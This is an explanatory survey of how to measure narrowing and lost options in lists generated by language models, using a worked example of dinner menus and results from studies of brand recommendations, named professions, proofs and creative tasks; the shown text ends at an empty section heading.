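# Diversity loss and missing options in menus generated by language models: how to measure narrowing, and whether post-training causes it

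## What is a generated menu, and what does it mean for it to narrow?

A *menu* is any list of options that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates for a person or a program to choose from. A person might ask for dinner ideas or names for a dog. A shopping app might ask for five brands and show them to a customer who never sees the request. Many researchers suspect that these menus cover a smaller range than they could, with the same few options recurring, and that this is partly due to post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant.

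Requests for menus are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and 15.2% of them involved brainstorming or looking for ideas. Shopping questions produce menus even when nobody asks for a list. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and AI search overviews, 700 of 836 answers recommended at least one product or brand. Some gave a main pick with alternatives, others gave one option per type of product, and others gave an unranked list.

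A list matters because people rarely choose options they never see. Marketing researchers have long described buying as a process in which a buyer first forms a small "consideration set" from everything on sale and then picks from it. Buyers used to fill that set largely from memory or from a shop's shelf. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, point out that a model now fills it without working from a catalogue. A reader therefore can't see what is missing from a generated menu the way a shopper can see what a shop doesn't stock. Because the list has room for a limited number of names, *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) treats inclusion as the outcome that matters, recorded as in or out for each answer and as a rate over many answers.

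The omissions can be large. Malthouse and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five product categories. They asked each model 40 times per category, with web search switched off, which produced 240 lists per category. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of cordless drills, while Craftsman, a big and well-established brand, appeared in none. L.L.Bean did not appear in any list of hiking jackets.

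### How a model writes a list

A language model writes a menu one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, rather than reading it from a stored list. At each step, the network scores every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the longer text. If the first line of the menu is "pizza", that changes the probability of everything that could appear on the second.

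*Temperature* is a setting that stretches or evens out the pieces before the throw. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing $v$ is

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the model's own probabilities stand. Suppose they are 62% for "pasta", 30% for "chicken" and 8% for "lentils". At $T = 0.5$ they become about 80%, 19% and 1%; at $T = 2$, about 49%, 34% and 17%. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token wins every time.

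Temperature alone never reduces an option's probability to zero, but truncation can. Under *top-k* sampling, the software keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Under *top-p* sampling, it keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With $p = 0.9$ in the example, pasta and chicken already reach 92%, so lentils drop out and can't be chosen at that point in the text, however many times sampling is repeated. Truncation is sensible because the least probable tokens are mostly nonsense, but it also removes good options that are rare.

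With little or no truncation, sampling should produce a fair amount of variety. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so even a run of the most likely tokens is rare. If the top token has a 45% chance at each of seven steps, that exact run comes up about once in 270 attempts. Identical menus are therefore a sign of very lopsided probabilities. Even if a model had a 90% chance of choosing its most likely item at each of four places in a list, the list made up of those four items would appear 66% of the time, and five times in a row only 12% of the time.

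Raising the temperature makes rare options more likely, even when a model strongly favors one answer. Between two options at 99.9% and 0.1%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lifts the rare one to about 3%, so a web essay, *Generative AI mode collapse*, goes too far in calling the setting useless on models whose training has concentrated probability this heavily. But a higher temperature also lifts thousands of nonsensical tokens, and users often can't change the setting any more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message that rejects every temperature except the default of 1. With such models, users can vary little besides the wording of the request.

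The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. First, a network becomes a *base model* by learning to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) fully documents the open model family of the same name, for which the main part of this stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Everything after this stage is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. *Preference tuning* uses judgements about which of two answers is better, and there are two main ways to do it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The last stage is *reinforcement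 learning with checkable rewards*, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming, a program checks the results, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Not every developer uses every stage or keeps to this order. Ettinger and colleagues released the model as it stood after each stage, so other researchers can give every version the same request and see at which stage the answers change. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does this with 13 versions of Olmo 3, six of which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

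### Within a menu, between menus, between models

"Variety" can mean three things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. *Within-menu variety* is the variety among the options in a single list. *Across-menu variety* is the variety among the lists one model gives when it receives the same request repeatedly. *Across-model variety* is the variety among the lists of different models.

These can vary independently. A model might offer everyone the same ten dinners from ten countries, which is plenty of variety within the menu and none across menus. Another might give all Italian dishes on Monday and all Thai dishes on Tuesday, so its menus differ from each other but each covers only one cuisine. Someone who asks once sees only the variety within one menu, and sameness across menus shows up only when somebody gathers many answers. Sameness across models matters to anyone who asks a second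 chatbot for another opinion, and to a society in which millions of people consult a few systems.

Papers use different terms for these levels, and the terms don't match exactly. Jiang and colleagues use "intra-model repetition" and "inter-model homogeneity", which for menus mean low variety across one model's menus and across models. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on output variation, distinguishes diversity between responses from the presence of several perspectives within one response, and observes that current models tend towards the second at the expense of the first. If so, a model may offer a varied menu but repeat it from one request to the next. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, borrow three terms from ecology: alpha for diversity within one model's pool of answers, beta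 for differences between models, and gamma for the diversity of all answers pooled. Alpha compares whole answers from one model, so for lists it corresponds to variety across menus, not within one.

A case in the same paper shows how much the level matters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time" and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Most answers gave one metaphor, but 132 gave a menu of several. Counting every metaphor in every answer, the *effective number of options* was 6.23, meaning that the uneven mix was as diverse as about six equally common metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, it was 1.86, and 85.1% of those answers used a river. Of the 37 comparisons in the whole collection, 26 never appeared in a single-metaphor answer. The menus added these ideas, but they also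 made the pool look far more varied than the models' first choices were.

Claims that "all the models give the same answers" need one more comparison. Two models can be called interchangeable only if their lists differ from each other no more than repeated lists from one of them do. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) makes this comparison for 18 models, using 25 measures of text. Both differences are measured on answers to the same prompt, so the shared topic and format reduce them equally.

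### Narrowing and preference removal

*Narrowing* means that a model offers a smaller range of options than an earlier version of it, another model or a human population. A menu of four dishes is therefore narrow only relative to one of these baselines. Papers often call narrowing "mode collapse" or "diversity collapse", terms that usually refer to a loss of variety after post-training.

Saying that a menu has narrowed also requires deciding what counts as a separate option. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) offer a sensible rule in *NOVELTYBENCH*, a test of how many different answers models give. They count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, "spaghetti carbonara" and "classic carbonara with spaghetti" are one option, and so are a story and a retelling that only changes the characters' names.

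Narrowing is not always bad. A question about the capital of France should get only one answer. Dhingra gives the example of a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answers should agree on safe doses but offer a range of treatments. Her survey treats recommendations as a mixed case, because a good recommender fits its list to the user's tastes, which reduces variety, without limiting the user to those tastes, which requires more variety.

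The second idea is *preference removal*, which means that options some people would choose no longer appear in the menus, however often the request is repeated. This is a working term. The closest term in the literature is probably "erasure", which Dhingra uses for demographic groups that become statistically invisible in what models write. Preference removal concerns options and the people who want them, whatever demographic group those people belong to.

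Diversity loss and the absence of options people want can each occur without the other. Suppose a model suggests ten dinners from ten countries, different ones each time, but all of them contain meat. The menus are varied by any count of dishes or cuisines, but a vegetarian can't eat anything on them. Now suppose a family only ever wants one of three soups. If a model cuts its list from thirty dinners to those three soups, the menu has narrowed drastically, but the family has lost nothing. Training might also replace one dish with another, which can leave every count of variety unchanged even though the people who wanted the first dish have lost it. A measure of variety can't detect that loss because it doesn't account for what people want.

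The drills and jackets show how hard the full definition is to meet. Craftsman's absence from 240 lists is an omission, and some people do buy Craftsman drills. But "no longer" requires an earlier model that did list the brand, and Malthouse and colleagues did not compare versions from before and after training. No test can fully establish "however often the request is repeated" either, since it has to stop after some number of lists. The models could still produce both brands when prompted differently. When the researchers described a shopper's needs without naming a brand, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When they borrowed phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%. The range that a model shows under ordinary requests (its *accessible* diversity) can thus be much smaller than the range it can be prompted to produce (its *latent*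 diversity). A shopper who types "I am looking for a cordless drill" sees only the accessible range.

### Ten dishes and two models

The later calculations use an invented example. Suppose a request for dinner ideas has exactly ten valid answers, each a different dish, and each person in a population has one dish they want most.

| Cuisine | Dish | People who want it most (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | Pizza | 20 |
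| Italian | Carbonara | 10 |
| Mexican | Tacos | 15 |
| Mexican | Mole | 5 |
| Indian | Dal | 10 |
| Indian | Biryani | 10 |
| Japanese | Ramen | 10 |
| Japanese | Sushi | 10 |
| Ethiopian | Doro wat | 5 |
| Lebanese | Mujaddara | 5 |

Model B is Model A after further tuning. Each model receives the same request five times, and each reply is a menu of four dishes.

| Request | Model A | Model B |
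|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pizza, tacos, dal, ramen | Pizza, tacos, ramen, biryani |
| 2 | Pizza, tacos, biryani, sushi | Pizza, tacos, ramen, biryani |
| 3 | Pizza, carbonara, dal, doro wat | Pizza, tacos, ramen, biryani |
| 4 | Pizza, carbonara, ramen, mujaddara | Pizza, tacos, ramen, biryani |
| 5 | Tacos, biryani, sushi, mole | Pizza, tacos, ramen, biryani |

Before doing any arithmetic, the reader may like to guess which model serves these people better.

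## How much of a reference set do the menus cover?

Model B is better for someone who asks only once. Its menu includes the favourite dish of 55% of people, the most that any four dishes could cover. Model A's five menus include the favourites of 55%, 55%, 45%, 45% and 40% of people, an average of 48%. But someone whose favourite is carbonara, dal, sushi, mole, doro wat or mujaddara can ask Model B five times and never see it. These people make up 45% of the population, and Model A offered each of them their favourite at least once.

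Let $R$ be the reference set, the list of valid options, and let $M$ be the set of different options that appear anywhere in a batch of menus. Then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Precision is the share of the offered options that are valid. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the valid options that the menus contain. If $w_r$ is the share of people who want option $r$ most, then

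$$\text{Weighted coverage} = \sum_{r \in M \cap R} w_r$$

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage | 10 of 10 dishes | 4 of 10 dishes |
| Weighted coverage | 100% | 55% |
| Average chance that one menu holds a person's favourite | 48% | 55% |

Precision doesn't distinguish the two models, since both offer only real dinners. It can also mislead, because the easiest way to avoid wrong answers is to give few answers. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested how accurately and fully models report facts from structured records. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision but came last on a score that combined precision with coverage.

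Plain and weighted coverage can give very different scores. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of the public's views on a contested question a model's answer represents. On gun control they found six distinct views. An answer that reflected only the most popular view (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, on plain coverage but 0.66 on weighted coverage. Similarly, leaving mole and doro wat off a menu lowers plain coverage as much as leaving off pizza and tacos, but it lowers weighted coverage much less because fewer people want them. Weighted coverage is therefore fair to the average person but gives little weight to the people who wanted mole.

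### Counting the people who lose their favourite

Preference removal can now have a number. It is the share of people whose favourite appeared in the earlier menus and does not appear in the later ones:

$$\text{Removal} = \sum_{r \in (M_{\text{before}} \cap R) \setminus M_{\text{after}}} w_r$$

From Model A to Model B, it is 45%. The average chance of finding a favourite rose over the same change, so anyone who tracks only the average will record an improvement. Someone who wants tacos finds them in three of Model A's five menus and all five of Model B's. Gains like this one, weighted by the number of people, add 22 points to the average. The losses subtract only 15 points, because Model A rarely offered the less popular dishes in the first place. For example, a person who wants mole goes from a one-in-five chance to none, which barely lowers the average.

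Weighted coverage also falls by 45 points, but only because Model B added nothing that Model A lacked. Suppose a further round of training replaces biryani with dal. Coverage stays at 4 of 10 and weighted coverage at 55%, but removal is 10% because the 10% of people who wanted biryani have lost it. Losses and gains need separate columns because they can cancel out in both coverage measures.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, report such columns for test questions that a model can answer correctly at least once in many attempts. They compare models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In one small comparison, each version solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same, so training had lost two and gained two. In the overall results for ProRL-1.5B-v2, both versions solved 2,388 questions, the trained version alone solved 48, the earlier version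 alone solved 175, and neither solved 793. The trained model retained 93% of what the earlier one could solve. By the same calculation, Model B retained 40% of Model A's dishes.

Measures of distance between two distributions can also be small when an answer is missing. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing varied human preferences, give the example of three answers that 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose. A model that gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses, but its total variation distance from the human distribution (half the sum of the absolute differences) is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

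Removal counts the people whose favourite is missing from the menu but doesn't measure how much they mind. The formula gives each person a single favourite, so it counts a carbonara lover who would happily eat pizza the same as a vegetarian facing a menu of meat. Data on all the options each person finds acceptable would fix this.

### What to compare the menus with

The formulas all depend on $R$, and there are several places to get it.

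*Human answers* are the natural reference set for measuring what people want, because they also supply the weights. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people in the United States, who wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements and rated answers from eight models. The researchers grouped people by their votes and counted a view as covered if its holders, on average, gave the answer at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represented them. Adjusted for differences between questions, coverage averaged 0.39 across the models and weighted coverage averaged 0.48. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) instead break free-form crowd answers into separate claims and check which ones a model makes.

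A reference set collected from a sample of people can miss reasonable options because it contains only what those people thought of. If 1% of the population wants a dish, a survey of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who wants it. The set also depends on whom the researchers ask. Ten diners from Milan would produce a reference set without mole, and a model that never suggests mole would lose no marks for the omission. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to record who proposed each option and who judged it reasonable, and to look deliberately for options that models rarely produce.

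*A catalogue or an encyclopedia list* is better for finding out what is missing. Checking a menu against one is how anyone could notice the missing Craftsman drills. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises existing studies of viewpoint coverage for reporting how much models cover without discussing which topics they leave out. But a catalogue gives every entry equal weight. A composer whom nobody plays counts as much as Mozart, so low coverage of a catalogue may be no loss to anyone.

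Menus from *the same model before tuning* can serve as a reference set, though the study of drills and jackets had no such menus. Comparing against them can't detect options that both versions omit, like the 793 questions that neither version of ProRL solved. The earlier menus also include irrelevant content. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), diversity appears to drop after tuning largely because tuned models leave out such content and merge several answers into one. An evaluator should therefore discard invalid options before counting the lost ones.

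Measuring preference removal takes two of these references at once: earlier menus and human answers.

### Incomplete lists and names that don't match

Real reference sets are incomplete. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, by Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), mentions that Wikipedia lists 12 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, while the mathematical literature contains at least 200. A model that always gives Euclid's proof covers 8% of Wikipedia's list and at most 0.5% of the proofs in the literature.

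Gaps in the reference set also make precision look worse than it is, because a valid option missing from the set counts as an error. Reading the rejected answers can correct this, and *The Shared Word* (2026) shows how to do so without much work. It tests models on Dutch puzzles in which one word must fit three clues. The researchers read every rejected answer that they had not yet reviewed and that occurred at least six times. Only three of these 532 answers were valid, and the researchers then rescored every model with a longer answer key. The same check on a list of dinner ideas would probably find far more missed answers, because a request for dinner ideas has many more valid answers than a puzzle with three clues.

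The scores also depend on the matching rule. If Model B writes "margherita" instead of "pizza", a program that compares exact strings finds only three valid dishes, so precision falls to 75% and weighted coverage falls from 55% to 35%, even though the food is the same. Matching too loosely inflates coverage. If any dish from a cuisine counts as a match for the whole cuisine, Model B covers four of six cuisines and has a weighted coverage of 90%.

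The same effect shows up in real data. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, grouped human book reviews by the topics they raise and counted how many of these groups appeared in generated reviews. Gemini 2.5, writing as a series of different personas, covered 98% of the topics, while GPT-4.1 covered 63% at best. Coverage of whole perspectives, meaning combinations of topics within a review, was considerably lower for every model. Readers therefore can't interpret a coverage figure without knowing how finely the researchers divided the options.

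### Physicists, poets and proofs

Kirsten and colleagues define *epistemic coverage* as the portion of all valid answers to a question that a system provides. They call coverage narrow when the number of valid answers provided falls below some threshold. They do not set the threshold, since a student collecting proofs needs more alternatives than someone checking a fact, so deciding whether coverage is narrow still takes judgement.

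Their method depends on whether the set of valid answers is finite. If it is, researchers can list the answers, at least approximately, and count them. If it is infinite, as with poems or proofs, they must first sort the answers into classes and count those. Some questions are also underspecified. The best answer to "Recommend me a good book", for example, depends on the reader's age, interests and language. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify 500 short English questions from real chats, and it labeled about 75% as having more than one valid answer.

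The *professions* test uses a finite reference set. Kirsten and colleagues asked ten models to name a well-known chemist, composer, computer scientist, physicist, poet or woman philosopher, or to write a poem, story, article, quotation or short biography about one. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts 100 times. GPT-4o extracted the main person from every answer. String matching and a language model merged variants of the same name, such as "Tim Berners-Lee" and "Sir Timothy Berners Lee". GPT-4o then judged whether people missing from Wikipedia's list were genuine and well known. This last check matters for precision because models can give wrong answers, as when Qwen 2.5 named Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

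| Profession | People on Wikipedia's list | Different people named | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman philosopher | 316 | 77 | 24% |
| Chemist | 670 | 153 | 23% |
| Computer scientist | 708 | 125 | 18% |
| Physicist | 1,077 | 70 | 6% |
| Poet | 2,499 | 147 | 6% |
| Composer | 4,983 | 121 | 2% |

These figures combine all ten models and all six formats. Individual models were much narrower. In ten answers to the same prompt, they named on average between 1.9 (Gemini 3) and 4.0 (Qwen 2.5) different people. When asked for articles about a physicist, Llama 4 wrote all 100 about Stephen Hawking. No model mentioned the well-known composers John Williams or Hans Zimmer.

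The *proofs* test covers the case where the set of valid answers is infinite. Each model wrote ten proofs for each of nine theorems, and GPT-5 sorted the proofs by strategy. The models in the paper's illustration gave only Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. For Fermat's little theorem, the GPT models preferred a proof using Euler's theorem and the Gemini models used induction, so a second chatbot from the other family would have added a different approach. GPT-5 was instructed to ignore whether a proof was correct, so the test measures the variety of approaches and not strictly the coverage of valid answers.

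Each row of the table is based on about 6,000 answers. If every answer had been a name picked at random from the list, the models would have covered over 99% of the physicists, rather than 6%, and about 70% of the composers. But nobody picks a well-known composer at random from 4,983 people. Kirsten and colleagues argue that, because the lists are incomplete, coverage of the full range must be low too. That is likely, but it doesn't strictly follow, since a model could skip the listed people and name valid unlisted ones. The lack of a human comparison is a bigger gap, because if 6,000 people were asked for a famous physicist, a great many would name Einstein.

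### From accessible to latent diversity

Kirsten and colleagues also tested whether the models could name more people when pressed. On the professions prompts, they collected ten answers in each of four ways:

| Way of asking | Kind of diversity | Median gain in names per model | Different names from all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same prompt in ten separate chats | Accessible | (baseline) | 227 |
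| A new chat each time, with a list of the people already named and an instruction to avoid them | Latent | +85 | 275 |
| One chat, with nine requests for a different person | Between the two | +83 | 511 |
| One prompt that requests ten different responses | Between the two | +51 | 345 |

The gains are measured in different valid names over all 36 prompts, and the typical model started from 59. Every model improved under every alternative. The exclusion list and the simple follow-up question were statistically indistinguishable, which helps users because typing "Can you suggest a different person?" is easier than keeping a list of physicists to exclude.

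Asking for ten responses at once, the method closest to a menu, yielded the fewest names per model of the three alternatives. Across all models together, though, it yielded more names than the exclusion list. Kirsten and colleagues explain that exclusion leads different models through the same sequence of famous names, so their answers overlap. So a prompting method that widens one model's range can still produce little variety across models.

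They describe latent diversity as an approximate upper bound on what a model can produce. With the exclusion list, Gemini 3 did reach an average of 88 names per prompt over 100 rounds, but the bound isn't reliable. When GPT-4o wrote stories about a poet, ordinary sampling produced 21 valid names and the exclusion method produced one. Weak models also ran out of real people to name, and 71% of Qwen 2.5's names were invalid. A low latent diversity score may therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the method failed.

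Puzzles give a cleaner test, because researchers can count every solution. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) asked models to match five items with five values, given a list of exclusions that left two, four or six solutions. On the six-solution puzzles, the most common solution made up 58–72% of the valid answers, compared with about 26% if the models had chosen evenly. When the researchers added facts that ruled out every solution except one, the models found that solution 95–100% of the time on average, even when they had rarely given it before. The added facts also make a puzzle easier, so success shows only that the model can reach the solution with help.

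A model may thus still be able to produce an option that is missing from its ordinary menus, as with the Craftsman drills. But a person who has never heard of mujaddara can't hint at it, so removal is best measured with the prompts people actually use. Reporting the latent figure alongside that measurement shows whether better prompting could bring the option back.

### Other people as the ceiling

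*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) provides the human comparison that the Wikipedia lists lack. Its three tasks are thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten words as different from each other as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. No list of valid answers exists for these tasks, so the study uses a sample of human answers as the reference set and measures closeness in meaning instead of exact matches.

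An *embedding* model turns each text into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie near each other. Yang and colleagues simplify the space by keeping just enough dimensions to preserve 90% of the variation among the human answers. For every human answer, they measure the distance to its 15th-nearest human neighbour, and they take the median of these distances as the radius $\varepsilon$. Two texts match if they lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. With $H$ for the human answers, $M$ for the model's answers and $d$ for the distance to the nearest member of a set,

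$$\text{LLM-Cov} = \frac{|\{h \in H : d(h, M) \le \varepsilon\}|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{IBR} = \frac{|\{m \in M : d(m, H) \le \varepsilon\}|}{|M|}$$

*LLM Coverage* (LLM-Cov) is the share of human answers that at least one model answer comes close to. The *In-Boundary Rate* (IBR) is the share of model answers that come close to at least one human answer, so it corresponds to precision. In the paper's illustration, four people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". The model's answers come close to three of the four human answers, so LLM-Cov is 3/4, and two of its three answers come close to a human answer, so IBR is 2/3.

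Papers that use embeddings don't always mean the same thing by coverage and recall. *SOL* (2026) explains that one common version of recall uses circles around the generated texts, whereas coverage uses circles around the reference texts. One change of sampling method in that paper raised recall by 6.6 points and coverage by 1.9. Yang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using a single radius, set by the human answers, in both directions.

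The best part of the design is its ceiling, which comes from a second group of people, equal in size to the reference group, that is scored the same way as the models. This group reaches only about 89%, because some answers are given by just one person, so 89% is the fair target for a model that gives the same number of answers. In the table, the most unusual answers are the 30% of human answers that are furthest from the others.

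| Coverage of human answers | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all model settings | 35.2% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| Best model setting | 62.2% | 66.6% | 55.3% |
| Other people | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Best model setting, most unusual answers | 27.4% | 15.3% | 25.6% |
| Other people, most unusual answers | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% |

The models mostly gave ordinary answers, with an average In-Boundary Rate of 94–98%, compared with 90–93% for people. But like Model B, they drew their valid answers from a small part of the range, and they fell furthest behind people on the answers that few people give. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage of the rope uses from 21% to 50%, while the In-Boundary Rate fell from 97% to 92%. A pool of 20,000 rope uses from all ten settings still covered only 84% as much as 2,000 people did.

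These results may not generalise far. The five models were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, well behind the best current models. The rope prompt asked for "feasible" uses in one to five words, which may have discouraged odd ideas. The fan fiction comparison is the weakest, because the models wrote complete stories on request, whereas the human texts were written for readers of a fan site. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this difference from the models' own narrowness.

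Two human annotators and two language models judged 600 pairs of texts to check whether closeness in the embedding space matches what people would call similar. They didn't know where the texts came from or whether the method had counted them as matches. For rope uses, they found the human and model answers clearly similar in 77% of the pairs the method counted as covered and 23% of those it counted as uncovered. The two humans alone gave almost the same figures, 76% and 25%. For fan fiction, only 32% of covered pairs clearly shared an event, against 11% of uncovered ones. Agreement among the four judges was moderate. These results suggest the measure is reasonably trustworthy for short options such as rope uses, which are also the most like menu items of the texts tested. For stories it mostly detects a loose similarity, so a "covered" story may still have a plot that no model wrote.

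## How varied are the menus by item, category and rank?

For many requests, there is no list of valid answers or sample of human answers, but an evaluator can still compare the menus with each other. The simplest measure is the number of distinct items, which is ten dishes across Model A's five menus and four across Model B's.

That count treats a dish that appears once the same as a dish that appears every time. To include frequency, let $p_i$ be the share of all places in the menus that option $i$ fills. Five menus of four dishes have 20 places. In Model A, pizza fills 20% of them, tacos 15%, five other dishes 10% each and the last three 5% each. In Model B, four dishes fill 25% each. *Shannon entropy* measures, in bits, how hard it is to guess which dish fills a place picked at random:

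$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 3.18 bits for Model A and 2.00 for Model B. These numbers are hard to interpret because entropy is a logarithm. The drop looks like 37%, and with natural logarithms Model A's score would be 2.21 instead of 3.18. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, points out that entropy measures uncertainty, and that raising the base of the logarithm to the power of the entropy gives a measure of diversity, the effective number of options. This number is about 9.1 for Model A ($2^{3.18}$) and 4 for Model B ($2^{2.00}$), so Model B's menus are 56% less varied.

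The effective number belongs to a family called *Hill numbers*, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ sets how much the common options count. At $q = 0$ the formula gives the number of distinct items. As $q$ approaches 1, it gives the effective number just calculated. At $q = 2$ it gives the *inverse Simpson* index, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where the sum is the chance that two random draws produce the same dish. As $q$ grows without limit, it gives one divided by the share of the most common answer. Pooling two equally varied collections with no items in common doubles each of these numbers, so ratios between them make sense.

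| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct dishes ($q = 0$) | 10 | 4 |
| Shannon entropy | 3.18 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Effective number of dishes ($q = 1$) | 9.1 | 4 |
| Inverse Simpson ($q = 2$) | 8.3 | 4 |
| One divided by the modal dish's share ($q = \infty$) | 5 | 4 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap between menus | 0.24 | 1 |

The choice of order matters most when some options are rare. Suppose a model fills 95% of the places with Model B's four dishes, in equal shares, and 5% with the other six. Its menus have ten distinct dishes, an effective number of 5.0 and an inverse Simpson index of 4.4. If more training then removes the six rare dishes, the distinct count falls by 60% but the inverse Simpson index falls by only about 10%. Anyone looking for preference removal should therefore also report the low orders, although these need many more menus to be reliable. If one dish simply replaces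 another, the result is the same at every order.

### Comparing menus in pairs

The *Jaccard index* compares two menus directly. It divides the number of options they share by the number of different options in the two together:

$$J(M_1, M_2) = \frac{|M_1 \cap M_2|}{|M_1 \cup M_2|}$$

Model A's first two menus list four dishes each and share two of them, pizza and tacos. They contain six different dishes between them, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, even though half of each menu is shared. The average overlap across all ten pairs of menus is 0.24 for Model A and 1 for Model B.

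Averaging over pairs also loses information. Suppose there are three menus of three dishes each. In the first case, pizza is on all three and nothing else repeats. In the second, each pair of menus shares a different dish. Every pair has an overlap of 1/5 in both cases, but the menus offer seven dishes in the first and six in the second. The pooled effective numbers also differ, at 6.2 and 5.7, so I would report the pooled number next to the average overlap. Van Dam uses the same example, with industries in place of menus and occupations in place of dishes, to argue against measuring diversity through pairwise similarity at all.

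### Cuisines, continents and who draws the lines

Model A's menus cover 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 cuisines, an average of 3.4, while Model B's repeated menu covers 4. An evaluator who scores each menu separately and averages the results will therefore report that tuning made the menus more varied, even though Model A covers 6 cuisines across all its menus and Model B only 4.

Ecologists meet the same problem when they sample a forest in plots, because every plot can be rich in species while all the plots contain the same ones. Hill numbers of order 1 solve it by splitting the overall diversity exactly into two factors:

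$$D_{\text{overall}} = D_{\text{within}} \times D_{\text{between}}$$

$D_{\text{within}}$ comes from the average entropy of the individual menus. $D_{\text{between}}$ can be read as the number of completely different menus that would give the same overall diversity, so with five menus it runs from 1 to 5. For cuisines, Model A has an overall diversity of 3.2 × 1.6 = 5.1 and Model B has 4 × 1 = 4. Model B's overall diversity is lower because its menus vary proportionally less from one another, which outweighs the greater variety within each menu. Ecologists call the within, between and overall figures alpha, beta and gamma diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues use alpha for the diversity of a model's whole pool of answers, which corresponds to the overall figure here.

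The size of the loss depends on how fine the categories are. The table adds a coarser level, the continent each cuisine comes from.

| Level | Distinct overall, A → B | Effective number overall, A → B | Average distinct per menu, A → B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish | 10 → 4 | 9.1 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Cuisine | 6 → 4 | 5.1 → 4 | 3.4 → 4 |
| Continent | 4 → 3 | 3.3 → 2.8 | 2.6 → 3 |

The same menus lost 60% of their dishes, 33% of their cuisines and 25% of their continents. No single figure is the correct one, because the level that matters depends on what a person wants to eat. The loss of cuisines matters to someone who wants Ethiopian food, while the loss of dishes matters to someone who wants carbonara. A good report would give figures for at least two levels, use the same categories for both models and fix those categories before anyone looks at the menus, since otherwise it is easy to pick the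 level that shows the desired result.

How varied a menu looks by category also depends on who drew up the categories. An existing scheme reflects the people who made it. If an Italian cook split Italian food into a dozen regional categories but put all Indian food in one, a model that offered only Italian dishes would look varied. Letting a program group the answers avoids that bias, but the groups can't include a cuisine that no model mentioned, so the omission doesn't show up as an empty category.

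### Generative monoculture

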